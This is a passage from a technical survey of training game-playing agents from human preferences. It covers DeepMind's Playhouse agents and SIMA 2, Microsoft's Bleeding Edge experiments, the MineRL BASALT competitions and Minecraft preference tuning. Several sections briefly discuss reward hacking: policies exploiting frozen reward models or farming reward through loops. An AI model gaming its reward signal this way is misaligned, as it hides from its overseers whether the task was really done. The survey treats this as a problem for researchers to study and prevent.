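where x_t stands for everything observed up to step t. In the example, the rewards add up to +1.5 over the first ten seconds, −0.2 over the next ten and −0.9 over the last ten. The total of 0.4 is simply the final utility minus the initial one.

Defining reward as the change in utility avoids a problem with ordinary reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to every utility does not affect the reward, and the loss on unmarked pairs pushes the reward towards zero when nothing notable happens.

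It also gives some protection against loops like those that could arise in Atari, where a policy might collect reward by repeatedly stepping towards a key and back. If dropping the duck lowers the utility as much as picking it up raised it, repeating the two gives no net reward. The protection is incomplete because the utility depends on the whole episode so far and need not return to its old value. Training also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step. At 3.75 steps a second, a loss ten seconds away has only about a fifth of the weight of an immediate gain, so a loop can still have a positive discounted return.

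The team also tried a more direct method, training a network to predict at each step whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. A policy trained on these predicted marks beat the clone but did significantly worse than one trained on changes in utility. Perhaps the exact time of a click is too arbitrary to predict well, whereas the pairwise loss works as long as the click falls somewhere between two times.

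### Swapped instructions

The reward model started from the clone's weights and kept training on the cloning and matching losses alongside the marks. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, the software also created an artificial failure by replacing either the setter's instruction or the solver's reply with one from another episode. For example, a solver that correctly fetched a pillow has almost always failed if the new instruction is to count the bananas.

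These examples require no extra human labeling. Picking up an object is usually a good sign in the Playhouse, so a reward model could predict many marks without using the instruction. That shortcut no longer works once the same video appears with the wrong instruction and counts as a failure. When the team replaced correct answers in a test episode with wrong ones, the reward model scored them negatively, though it scored plausible wrong answers less negatively than incoherent ones.

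### Practising on recorded instructions

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people can supervise live. The team therefore rebuilt the house as it was at the start of each recorded episode and replayed the setter's movements and messages step by step while the policy acted freely as the solver. The reward model scored the result. The average score rose about as much on episodes held back from training as on the others, so the policy was not just memorising particular houses and instructions.

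A replayed setter cannot respond to the policy. If the policy asks which of two balls the setter means, the recording just plays whatever the person said next to the original solver. A policy trained this way gets no useful practice in asking for clarification, even though raters were instructed to count a relevant question as a good move.

As an alternative, the team cloned the setters too and let the two networks play together. Policies trained with the cloned setters did as well in live sessions with people and on easier test scenarios, but worse on hard ones. The cloned setters may have given too few difficult instructions.

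The policy started from the clone, and the cloning loss on human play stayed on throughout reinforcement learning, as it had in Atari. Its weight was 1 for movement and 5 for language, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 for the reinforcement-learning updates. The team applied a KL penalty against the original clone only to the decision of when to speak, because they found no other part of the policy needed it. The reward model stayed fixed during each training run. Frozen reward models had led to reward hacking in Atari, but here the policy began with competent behaviour and the cloning loss kept training it to imitate people.

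### Tests with people

In live sessions, setters gave the policy about 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode and judged whether it succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time. The 2022 paper reports this as 93% of human performance in some places and 92% in others, which implies that human solvers succeeded 96% or 97% of the time. The policy also finished tasks faster than the clone, especially tasks that involved movement.

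Live scores are biased, however, because people tend to give easier instructions to less competent partners, as *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* explains. This raises the clone's score most, so the true gain from human judgments is probably larger than the live scores indicate. For the same reason, the policy may be further from human performance than 92% or 93%.

A fixed set of 162 scenarios avoids this problem. The team drew them from episodes in which people had tried to find instructions that the clone would struggle with, such as arranging four pointed objects in a square. Software replays the start of each episode, forces the policy through the recorded actions, and then lets it continue alone. Each policy made ten attempts per scenario, and people marked each one as a success or failure. Raters are close to 90% accurate, and the procedure takes less than a sixth of the human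 time that live testing does.

The policy trained on human judgments did significantly better on these scenarios than the clone. It also beat a clone with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) despite having only 71 million itself, so training on judgments helped more than enlarging the network. The team did not compare it with a clone trained on more demonstrations, which would have been a harder test. In 2021 the same team had found that clones kept improving with more data, and concluded that they probably still had too little of it.

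Human marks improved the policy in ways that practice alone did not. The team also trained a policy by reinforcement learning on six tasks for which a program could check success, such as putting one named object next to another. This policy did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios. The policy trained on human marks never received the programmed rewards, but its success rate at placing objects next to each other was roughly double the clone's. Further cloning had stopped helping on that task.

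### Two rounds of building towers

The Atari software collected new labels and updated the reward model in hundreds of small steps. The Interactive Agents Team did this in two large steps, and only for instructions to build a tower.

In the first round, setters asked the clone to build towers in 55,000 episodes. Raters marked the recordings, and the team trained a reward model and a new policy. In the second round, the new policy built towers in another 66,000 episodes. The team added these episodes to the earlier data and trained both networks again, starting from the clone's weights.

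People then judged each policy on tower scenarios kept out of training. Google DeepMind reports success rates of 28% for the clone, 57% after the first round and 72% after the second. Human players succeeded 61% of the time, so the final policy did better than the people it had first learned to copy.

It is unclear why the second round helped. The new episodes showed a more capable policy, which improved coverage, but they also more than doubled the amount of data. The team did not collect 121,000 episodes from the clone alone to separate the two effects.

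### Weaker gains in conversation

The policy improved more at moving things than at answering questions. The team has no firm explanation and suggests borrowing ideas from research on chatbots. The training weights may be part of the reason. The cloning loss had twice the weight of the reinforcement-learning update for movement, but fifty times the weight for language. The losses differ in size, so these weights are not directly comparable, but the policy probably had less freedom to depart from the recordings in its language than in its movement. Real dialogue was also impossible because the setters were replayed, so a solver's question could not change what the setter said next.

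### Short-sighted judgments

Raters find it easiest to judge what has just happened. The team warns that this could produce a policy that avoids any action people have often marked as a setback, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. Under the raters' instructions, for example, it is a negative event if the solver wanders into a room other than the bedroom where the duck belongs. But if the duck is in the pantry, the solver has to go there first. A careful rater would allow for this, but a network trained on many such marks might still learn to stay out of other rooms.

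The discount makes the policy depend heavily on these intermediate judgments. In the human recordings, completing an instruction took 39 seconds on average. At 0.96 per step, a reward that far ahead has about 0.3% of its full weight, so the eventual success barely reinforces the policy's first actions. If raters miss an essential early step, the final positive mark can barely compensate. Every mark also counts equally, whether the solver has picked up one book or finished the whole tower.

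### The amount of human work

The labelled episodes amount to about 30,000 hours of recordings. Raters could skip through them, but judging them still took far more effort than the nine hours of judging in the full Atari schedule. According to Google DeepMind, the whole project collected more than 25 years of interaction from hundreds of participants. At five minutes per episode, the tower experiment alone used about 10,000 hours of play.

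Some skills took much less human effort to add by demonstration. In the 2021 experiments, the clone learned from about one hour of new human play to clear all the objects off a table or shelf, an instruction missing from its original data. Clearing a table is easier than building a tower on request, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests trying demonstrations first when the policy lacks a skill that people can easily show. The team hoped that starting from a large network trained on internet data would reduce the need for human judgments.

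### What DeepMind's later game agents kept

DeepMind has since taken up that idea. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini, Google's large language and vision model, and plays commercial video games from the screen with keyboard and mouse commands. In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented it as the company's general game agent. That October, Knudsen (2026) reported in *Googles nye KI-agenter fullførte Minecraft på egen hånd* that newer Google agents had completed Minecraft on their own.

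SIMA 2 still learns first from human play, but programs largely replaced people as the judges in its second stage. Reinforcement learning used tasks with a function that checks success, for instance by reading text on the game's screen (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). In a further experiment, the policy practised in games it had not trained on, and Gemini scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions.

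People still judged attempts, but for other purposes. In tests, five people rated whether each video showed a success. People also compared pairs of attempts at the same instruction, and the team used a small set of these comparisons to adjust the scoring instructions until Gemini's scores agreed with people's preferences. Comparing whole attempts was practical again because each attempt started from a saved point in the game and covered a single task, with no open-ended conversation.

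In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2 at first met Gemini's threshold for success on fewer than a quarter of the tasks in a fixed set. After several rounds of practice, it met the threshold on all of them. Gemini supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the rise could partly reflect behaviour that Gemini scores too highly. In a second run, Gemini also chose the tasks. A person then guided the resulting policy through the game, which gave a more independent check. It got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

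## A console game: selecting one behaviour from many that players show

The clone in DeepMind's playroom often failed to do what people asked. A clone can also copy several competent behaviours when its developer wants only one. Jelley, Cao and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied this problem in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), using *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four Xbox game from 2020. They trained their agent in the same sequence as a chatbot, first cloning a large body of general play, then cloning a small chosen set, and finally training on preferences. A program supplied all the preference labels. In December 2025, Jelley and colleagues revised the work into a position paper in which they argue that developers should train game agents this way in general, with the experiment as a proof of concept.

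On the map they used, each team starts on a small island. A player appears at one of four starting points and runs to one of three launch pads, which throw the player onto different parts of the main island. The best pad depends on where the opponents are, so players use all three, and a clone does too. Jelley and colleagues wanted a policy that always took the left pad and, in a separate experiment, one that always took the right. The run takes about ten seconds, and a policy that acts at random never completes it.

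### Two rounds of cloning

Ten times a second, the policy receives a 128-by-128-pixel picture and outputs settings for 12 buttons and two joysticks. It is a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, with 103 million parameters and a memory of 32 pictures, or about three seconds. It first learned from 9,875 hours of recorded play by people of all abilities.

In 1,000 test attempts, this clone reached a pad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as players do. Many of the failures probably came from differences between the recordings and the test. The recordings feature thirteen characters, but the test used only one, Ninja. The policy also began each test with an empty memory, whereas a recorded match opens with an animation.

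For the second round, the team chose 300 recordings of Ninja running to a pad, 100 for each pad, and continued cloning on those. The policy then reached a pad in 89% of attempts and used the three pads more evenly.

A network trained only on the 300 chosen recordings failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy that had started with general play. If the network missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind, because none of the chosen players had ever been there. The policy that had started with general play sometimes turned round and went back to the pad.

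### A reward model built on the clone

The fine-tuned policy then made 2,400 attempts, 1,000 for training the reward model and 1,400 for testing it. The program ranked attempts that reached the preferred pad highest, followed by those that reached another pad, then those that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter attempts higher.

The 1,000 training rollouts make 499,500 pairs, and the largest label set uses all of them. The smallest set has 100 comparisons, which require only about 15 rollouts. With either pad as the target, a reward model trained on the smallest set matched the program's labels on about 90% of test pairs.

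The reward model needed so few labels because most of the network was already trained. Jelley and colleagues froze the fine-tuned policy's parameters, fed each rollout through it, and took the 1,024 numbers that the transformer produces at each step. One small network reduced these to three numbers per step, and another turned the whole sequence into a single score. Only these two networks, with about 340,000 parameters together, were trained on the preference labels. Cloning had already trained the policy to encode information that helps predict a player's next move, probably including the character's position and the pad it was heading for, so the reward model only had to learn from the labels which of these things to reward.

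For comparison, the team replaced the policy's numbers with a random projection of each picture's pixels. Reward models using these projections were less accurate at every size of label set, and their accuracy varied widely between runs. But the comparison favours the cloned policy, because its numbers summarise three seconds of play while the projection covers a single picture. A network trained on ordinary photographs would have been a fairer comparison.

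The 90% figure is also easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose 30% of rollouts reach the preferred pad, 59% reach another and 11% reach none. Both rollouts would end the same way in about 45% of pairs, and in those pairs the program ranks the shorter rollout higher. A network can easily detect length here because the software filled out short rollouts with black pictures. If routes to the three pads take similar times, a model that measured only length would match the program's ranking on about four pairs in five. The random-projection models received the same black pictures but did worse, so the clone's representations did help.

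When the right pad was the target, the accuracy of the random-projection models fell to about 20% as they received more labels. Jelley and colleagues suspect that these models learned to favour short rollouts from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test rollouts came from the same policy as the training ones, so a shortcut that matched the training labels should also have done better than chance on the test.

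The team estimates that a person could judge 100 pairs in under an hour. Ranking several rollouts at once would be quicker still. Five rollouts have 120 possible orders, so ranking them gives 6.9 bits of information, or 1.4 bits per rollout watched. That is nearly three times the 0.5 bits per rollout from comparing two. The team calculates a higher figure for ranking five, 2 bits per rollout, because it counts all ten pairwise comparisons as separate information. But some comparisons follow from others: if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C.

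### Reinforcing whole attempts

In the last stage, the policy ran to a pad, the reward model scored the whole rollout, and a simple algorithm called REINFORCE updated the policy. For each rollout, it changes the parameters in the direction

R · Σ ∇ log π(a | o), summed over the steps of the rollout

where R is the score and ∇ log π(a | o) is the change that makes the chosen action more likely. Every action in the attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. Because the learned scores have no fixed zero or scale, the team rescaled them to run from 0 for the worst training rollout to 1 for the best, a step they call crucial and often overlooked.

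Training took 600 updates of 16 attempts each, or 9,600 attempts in all, which is about a day of play. The game could not run faster than real time. For the left pad, the policy learned to go left consistently with every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons. More accurate reward models generally gave better results.

Jelley and colleagues also tried a KL penalty against the fine-tuned clone and found they didn't need it. They think this is because they trained only what they call the last layer, a small block that turns the transformer's output into controller settings and holds roughly 1% of the parameters. The rest of the network, which interprets the pictures, kept the parameters it had after cloning.

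The task probably also helped prevent reward hacking. Frozen reward models led to reward hacking in Atari, but those policies had millions of steps to find a loophole. Here, the policy had 600 updates, and in ten seconds there isn't much it can do to raise its score except run to the right place.

### Why the right pad was harder

After the same day of training, the policy reached the right pad in only about 40% of attempts, though going right looks no more difficult than going left. Inaccurate rewards can't explain this, because the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons agreed with the program almost perfectly.

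Jelley and colleagues found the cause in the fine-tuned clone's rollouts. Its runs to the left pad began fairly evenly from all four starting points, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began from the two points on the right side of the island.

If a quarter of all attempts ended at the right pad, and attempts were spread evenly over the starting points, the clone would have reached the right pad in about half its attempts from the left-hand points but only one in 200 from the right-hand ones. REINFORCE can only reinforce actions that the policy takes. If the policy had not changed, 24 of the 4,800 training attempts from the right-hand points would have reached the right pad, or about one every 25 updates.

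The gradient gives the same answer. If the policy goes right with probability p from a given starting point, the average push towards going right is proportional to

p(1 − p)(R_right − R_other)

where R_right is the average score for reaching the right pad and R_other is the average for everything else. With p at one half, p(1 − p) is 0.25. With p at one in 200, it is about 0.005, so learning starts out fifty times slower. Meanwhile, the reward model still scores a fast run to the wrong pad above a slow one, so from the right-hand points training mostly teaches the policy to reach the wrong pad sooner.

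A policy that always went right from the left-hand points and never from the right-hand ones would succeed in half its attempts. The observed 40% is close to that ceiling.

A KL penalty would have made this worse. If a policy always goes right, its KL divergence from the clone over a whole rollout is at least log(1/p), where p is how often the clone went right. This lower bound is 0.7 for the left-hand starting points and 5.3 for the right-hand ones, so the penalty would have been heaviest where the policy most needed to change.

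### How fine-tuning narrowed the clone

The first clone, trained on general play alone, reached the pads less often but by more varied routes. When the team skipped fine-tuning on the 300 chosen recordings and trained this clone with the same reward models, its results for the two pads were more alike, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate. Fine-tuning had therefore made the policy more reliable but removed some behaviour needed for later training.

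Choosing 100 recordings for each pad doesn't prevent this. Four starting points and three pads make twelve routes, and a set with equal numbers for each pad can still contain very few recordings of some routes. A developer who knows that preference training will follow could instead choose about 25 recordings of each route. In a larger game, it would be hard to list the routes in advance.

The network trained only on the chosen recordings showed even less variety, although those recordings were split equally among the pads. It took the left pad in fewer than 10% of attempts, compared with over 30% for the fine-tuned clone. In preference training, it did worse than the fine-tuned clone on the left pad but better on the right. These results varied a lot between runs, but they fit the same explanation, that the targets a policy can learn depend on what it already did before preference training.

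### Cloning the best-scored attempts

To fix this, Jelley and colleagues added another round of cloning, which they call preference fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. They scored the rollouts used to train the reward model, kept the top 20% and trained the last part of the policy to imitate them. This needed no new labels and took less than an hour of computing.

The extra cloning improved later training with every reward model when the target was the left pad. For the right pad, with the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons, the policy had stalled at a 40% success rate, but after the extra cloning it reached the pad nearly every time within the same number of attempts. The policy still needed reinforcement learning after the extra cloning.

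If nearly all of the top 200 of the 1,000 rollouts reached the right pad, only about two of them would have begun from the right-hand points, so the policy must have generalised from the other 198. It uses the same last layer for every starting point, so making that layer favour right-going movements in general would have raised the odds of reaching the pad from the right-hand points too, perhaps from one in 200 to one in 20. There would then have been successes for REINFORCE to use.

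Imitating the best rollouts doesn't always help. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, tried it in Minecraft with a cloned policy that takes a goal as an input. They kept the policy fixed and adjusted only the list of numbers that encodes the goal. Their method can use the game's reward instead of a human judge, marking the highest-scoring rollouts as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. On one task, cloning only the preferred rollouts lowered the score from 42.0 to 18.2, while a loss that also made the rejected rollouts less likely raised it to 57.2.

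Zhao and colleagues explain that imitating good rollouts does not discourage a common bad habit, because the good rollouts may contain it too. A rollout may also do well through luck. In Minecraft, a rollout can collect the most wood because it started beside a forest, and copying its movements won't help elsewhere. In *Bleeding Edge*, the preferred rollouts differed from the rest in where the character ran, which a policy can copy.

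Their results also support changing only a small part of a cloned policy. Training the whole network on the preferences improved its scores in familiar Minecraft worlds but often lowered them in unfamiliar ones, while adjusting only the goal improved scores in both.

### A rule that a program could already check

The program's whole rule was to prefer the right pad, then any pad, then the shortest time, so a developer who wanted this behaviour could have rewarded it directly. The study shows that a reward model can recover such a rule from very few labels, but a designer who wants an opponent to play "cautiously" has no such rule.

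Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that real use would generally need feedback from a designer, which could add errors to the labels.

The short task also made training easier. REINFORCE uses a single score for all the actions in an attempt, which is tolerable over 100 steps. A five-minute stretch of a match has 3,000 steps at the same rate, and one score would give very little information about which ones mattered.

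### Judging style and human likeness

Style is harder, and cloning may not be enough to capture it. Players of the same game, *Bleeding Edge*, vary widely in how they behave. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024) compared them with a GPT-based agent trained to play the game and found that the agent did not reproduce that variation.

Some recent methods train for style without asking anyone to judge it. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, start with an agent that already earns a high game score and try to make it play like a particular group of people, such as cautious beginners. Their reward model learns from pairs of clips, one from a human and one from the agent, and software always labels the human clip as better. The Atari team's automatic labels relied on the same assumption, but it is more reasonable here because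 the aim is to resemble the players, not to beat them. The agent often lost skills when Liu and colleagues switched it straight to the new reward, so they moved it gradually from the game's reward to the learned one. The resulting agent matched the target style better than the rival methods on 17 of 21 tasks.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used AI models to judge agents in a racing game. One model described clips of two agents side by side, and a language model used the descriptions to pick the better agent. Ties were not allowed. Describing the clips together made the descriptions more useful, because the task was only to decide which agent was better.

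Researchers mostly use human judges to test finished agents. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), people watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like movement. Recordings of real people won 74% of their comparisons. The best agent, which combined reinforcement learning with actions derived from human demonstrations, won 71%, compared with 43% for a plain clone and 14% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone.

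A follow-up, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), showed 21 pairs of videos to each of 22 evaluators. In a separate test, the evaluators had to tell agents from people. When the videos showed a simulated hand turning a pen, they often found no cues to judge by, and with the best agents they did little better than guessing. If a developer trained a reward model on judgements like these, many of the labels would be close to random.

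People can also judge an agent by playing against it. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 participants faced three kinds of opponent and chose the most human-like. Nine chose the one that combined a language model with reinforcement learning, five chose reinforcement learning alone, and one chose an agent labelled BT (probably a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules). The order didn't follow skill, since the BT agent won 13.3% of its games against people and the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone won 1.1%. None of the three scored above neutral for human likeness. Some participants said that opponents seemed human when they adapted to the participant's play, which a judge could easily miss in a clip of a second or two.

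A program's score can also be a poor guide to how well an agent plays with people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had each participant play the cooperative card game Hanabi with two different AI teammates and report in a questionnaire which one they preferred. The agents' scores with each other only weakly predicted their scores with people, and some agents that did better with other agents did worse with people. A developer who ranked rollouts by the agents' scores with each other could therefore train a worse teammate.

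*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that defining human likeness is harder than choosing an imitation method, and possibly more important. It proposes starting by removing behaviour that is clearly not human. Preference labels would suit this approach, since a judge who can't say which of two good runs looks more human can still reject a run in which the character keeps running into a wall.

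## Minecraft competitions: preference entries that did not beat cloning

A program could judge the runs in *Bleeding Edge* by a simple rule, but the MineRL BASALT competitions at NeurIPS 2021 and 2022 set Minecraft tasks that were hard to reduce to one, such as building a beautiful waterfall. Teams could train their agents however they liked, and people judged the results. In 2022, two teams set out to train agents on demonstrations and then on preferences, and both finished slightly below plain cloning.

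### Tasks, demonstrations and judges

A player had three minutes to find a cave, five to build a waterfall and take a picture of it, five to pen two animals of the same kind beside a village house, and twelve to build a new house in the village's style without harming the village. Pressing Escape ended the attempt, and in the waterfall task the view at that moment counted as the picture. Agents received only the game's screen and sent keyboard and mouse commands 20 times a second, so the house task could last up to 14,400 steps.

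*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers and OpenAI released over 600 hours of demonstrations. The dataset the organisers later published contains 361 hours, mostly from 20 paid contractors. Teams could also build on VPT, a network OpenAI had pretrained on online videos of people playing Minecraft. One version of VPT already obtained a diamond, which takes a long chain of steps, in 20% of its attempts. For the baseline entry, the organisers trained VPT further by behavioural cloning on each task's demonstrations.

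The organisers retrained the finalists' agents from the submitted code. Each team had up to four days of computing on one graphics card for all four tasks, and up to ten hours of human feedback from contractors during training.

For the final ranking, 65 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a Minecraft quiz watched pairs of videos, each pair starting from the same place in the same world. They chose the better player or declared a draw, and explained their choice in writing. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *BEDD* that the 3,049 comparisons cost $14,849.

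The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system for games, to turn the answers into a skill estimate for each agent, with a margin of uncertainty. They then subtracted the average rating for the task and divided by the spread of the ratings, or by 1 if the spread was less than 1. A score of 0 is therefore average for the field, and scores only show how an agent did relative to the others in that field.

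### KAIROS and KABasalt

KAIROS, a team mostly from the US Army Research Laboratory, built on IQ-Learn, an imitation method. Like the Atari agents, IQ-Learn estimates the value of each action, but it also infers a reward from these values. If an action is worth 5.0 and the situation it leads to is worth 4.5, the action's reward is about 0.5 (ignoring the discount on later rewards). Training on the demonstrations makes this inferred reward high for what the demonstrators did.

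KAIROS added a reward model to the VPT network and used the Bradley-Terry model to fit it to people's choices between videos of the agent's own attempts. One part of the loss for the action values favoured imitation, and another favoured actions that the reward model scored highly. The team also kept a cloning loss on the demonstrations and a KL penalty between each version of the policy and the one before. Because that penalty limits only how fast the policy changes, the policy could still drift far from the original clone, and only the two imitation terms held it back.

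KABasalt planned to pretrain with imitation and with preferences inferred from the demonstrations, then train a reward model on preference feedback. The team's main contribution was the software it had to write to make VPT work with the standard libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning. It was still developing the system after the competition, so its score probably reflects unfinished software more than the merits of learning from preferences.

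Both teams won research prizes, for which the competition's advisers favoured ambitious ideas even when the scores were low.

### Results

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
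| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The gaps between the preference entries and the baseline are too small to rank them. After the 2021 competition, the organisers thought a second round of judging could easily have reordered the top three, whose averages spanned 0.12. The averages of KAIROS, KABasalt and the baseline span only 0.06. KAIROS did slightly better than the baseline on caves and houses and worse on the other two tasks. The preference entries therefore showed no visible gain over the baseline, even though the baseline scored about 2.5 points below the human players.

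The competition results are also a poor test of preferences on their own. KAIROS changed the imitation method and added reinforcement learning and human comparisons all at once, and the competition did not include a version of its agent without the comparisons. The imitation method was probably not the weak part, because a team called Obsidian came second in 2021 using IQ-Learn alone.

Time for human feedback was also limited. KAIROS asked people to compare videos of agents attempting whole tasks, which takes far longer than comparing short Atari clips. The Mechanical Turk judges took about five minutes per pair. At that speed, ten hours gives 117 comparisons, or 29 per task. The judges also answered extra questions and wrote an explanation, so someone who only had to pick a winner would be faster, but the total would still be far below the thousands of labels used for Atari.

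The agents also had little practice. In a day, one game running at normal speed allows 480 three-minute searches for a cave or 120 twelve-minute attempts to build a house. By comparison, Jelley and colleagues used 9,600 attempts to teach a ten-second run.

The leading teams used human effort more efficiently. GoUp labelled nearly 26,000 images by hand to train detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. A fine-tuned VPT model moved the agent around until a detector found the target, then hand-written scripts placed pillars, walls and doors in a fixed order. The scripts built waterfalls at a rate closer to the human rate than other agents did, but the judges gave the agent poor marks for its choice of location and its pictures, both matters of taste that preference training is supposed to capture.

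UniTeam and voggite relied on the demonstrations. UniTeam's agent searched them for the moment most similar to its current situation and copied the demonstrator's next actions until the two situations diverged. Voggite improved the baseline by giving rare actions more weight in the cloning loss. For example, the click that pours the water in the waterfall task matters far more than any single step of the climb. Both teams got further without using any comparisons, so a developer with a few hours of human time should probably try better cloning first.

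### What a draw tells a reward model

The judges declared a draw in 28% of comparisons for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both animal pens and houses. The organisers used these judgements to rank the finished agents, not to train KAIROS's reward model, but a person comparing two attempts by one agent would have the same difficulty choosing a winner, and those attempts are probably even more alike than attempts by different teams' agents. However, the organisers chose the pairs that would most reduce uncertainty in the ratings, which tends to match agents of similar skill and may have raised the number of draws.

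When a reward model counts a draw as half a vote for each side, as in the Atari work, the push on the gap between the two scores is

push = P − ½

where P is the model's predicted probability that the judge prefers the first attempt. A positive push shrinks the first attempt's lead. For a clear choice of the first attempt, the push is P − 1 instead. At the start of training, the model gives both attempts about the same score, so P is ½. A clear choice then pushes the scores apart with a strength of ½, while a draw does nothing. If the model later comes to favour the first attempt with a probability of 0.73, a draw pulls the scores back together with a strength of 0.23.

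Draws can therefore correct a preference the model has wrongly learned, but the model can't learn what people want from draws alone, because giving every attempt the same score fits any number of draws perfectly. If 44% of 29 comparisons are draws, only 16 record a preference.

A draw also doesn't record why the judge chose it. Both houses may be good, or both players may have wandered for twelve minutes and built nothing. On the waterfall form, the organisers told judges that if neither player had made a waterfall, they should answer "Draw" to the question about the better location. One of those players may have climbed halfway up the mountain with the bucket while the other stood still. If the judge calls the whole comparison a draw because both failed, the reward model learns to give the climb no extra reward, and the agent loses a signal it needs early in training. Dropping draws would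 avoid this but also discard evidence that some differences, such as which way a player wandered, don't matter.

A clear choice between two failed attempts can mislead in another way. One judge of the waterfall task explained that the winner hadn't finished but "at least they seemed to know how to navigate and move around". A label like that rewards walking, which the pretrained network could already do.

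### The 2021 competition

The first competition had the same four tasks but no VPT. The contractors who judged it declared a draw about 80% of the time. The draw rate fell in 2022, perhaps because the agents were easier to tell apart, but Milani and colleagues caution that the change of judges may also explain it.

The team NotYourRL closely followed the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues. It ran out of time to collect human judgements, so a program ranked the clips instead. The program placed clips from demonstrations above the agent's, the agent's above a random policy's, and clips from late in an attempt above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the network trained by imitation alone and came third, as Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report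 in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*.

The team suspected that the labels contained too little information about the task. A network can tell a person's play from an agent's by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning what a waterfall is. Apart from the rule about time, no label compared two of the agent's clips, and an agent needs those comparisons to choose between its own behaviors. High accuracy on such labels is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will be useful.

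*DIP-RL* (2023) also inferred preferences from demonstrations and an agent's own play, and had more success on the simpler task of chopping trees. Its agent matched people on the maximum number of logs per episode and was competitive with the baseline methods, though learning was still unstable.

None of the top teams in 2021 used human feedback during training. KAIROS won that year with a classifier trained on about 82,000 hand-labelled images, a cloned policy for walking and scripts for much of the rest. Its 2022 entry followed the purpose of the competition more closely but finished below the baseline. The two scores are not comparable, because each depends on the other entries that year, but the team clearly ranked higher with its hand-engineered entry.

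Shah and colleagues also note that without a reward function, a team can hardly tell whether a change to its code has helped. Even the public leaderboard had too few judgements to be reliable, and its order was completely different from the final ranking. Reinforcement learning usually takes many rounds of adjustment, so the lack of a dependable score probably hurt preference methods more than cloning.

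### Tuning pretrained players on ranked attempts

Later work has produced clearer gains, mostly by using programs to judge attempts. Zhao and colleagues tested Preference Goal Tuning, their method of adjusting only a policy's goal, on 17 Minecraft tasks with two pretrained policies, GROOT and STEVE-1. They ranked attempts by the game's reward, typically using 180 preferred and 180 rejected attempts per task, and tuning changed only 512 numbers. Performance kept rising for up to three rounds when they repeated the process with new attempts.

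Zhao and colleagues report average relative improvements of 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. Much of both averages comes from a few tasks with very low initial scores. On one of them, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a relative gain of 517%. The median gain is 34% for GROOT and 30% for STEVE-1, excluding two tasks that STEVE-1 never completed. In altered worlds, with new starting places or tools, GROOT improved by 73.8% on average and STEVE-1 by 36.9%.

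STEVE-1 still scored zero after tuning on the two tasks it could not already do, because the ranked attempts were all failures and gave the tuning no success to reinforce. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent for *Grand Theft Auto V*. The agent first learns by supervised training, then practises inside a video model that imitates the game. Its attempts are scored by a program that answers questions about the video. According to the paper, without the supervised stage the network's attempts would be too noisy to yield useful preferences. To vary the starting points, the software first walks the agent backwards through the game with random turns. This could help with the kind of gap in coverage that held back the agent in *Bleeding Edge*.

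Zhao and colleagues left out building tasks, the ones most like BASALT's, because the game gives no reward for them. They tried human rankings on only one task, climbing a hill, with 40 preferred attempts and 40 rejected ones. GROOT's TrueSkill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0 after tuning, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.9, so the gain could be due to chance.

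## Simulated robot arms: fitting the policy to preferences without a reward model

Zhao and colleagues' Minecraft method fits the policy directly to preferences, using ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. It has no separate reward model, so a new policy can't exploit one the way policies exploited the frozen reward models in Atari. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. Nearly all the preference labels came from a program, a second policy that had already mastered each task using the true reward.

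### From the KL penalty to a loss on the policy

Take a task with a single step. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises, at each observation o,

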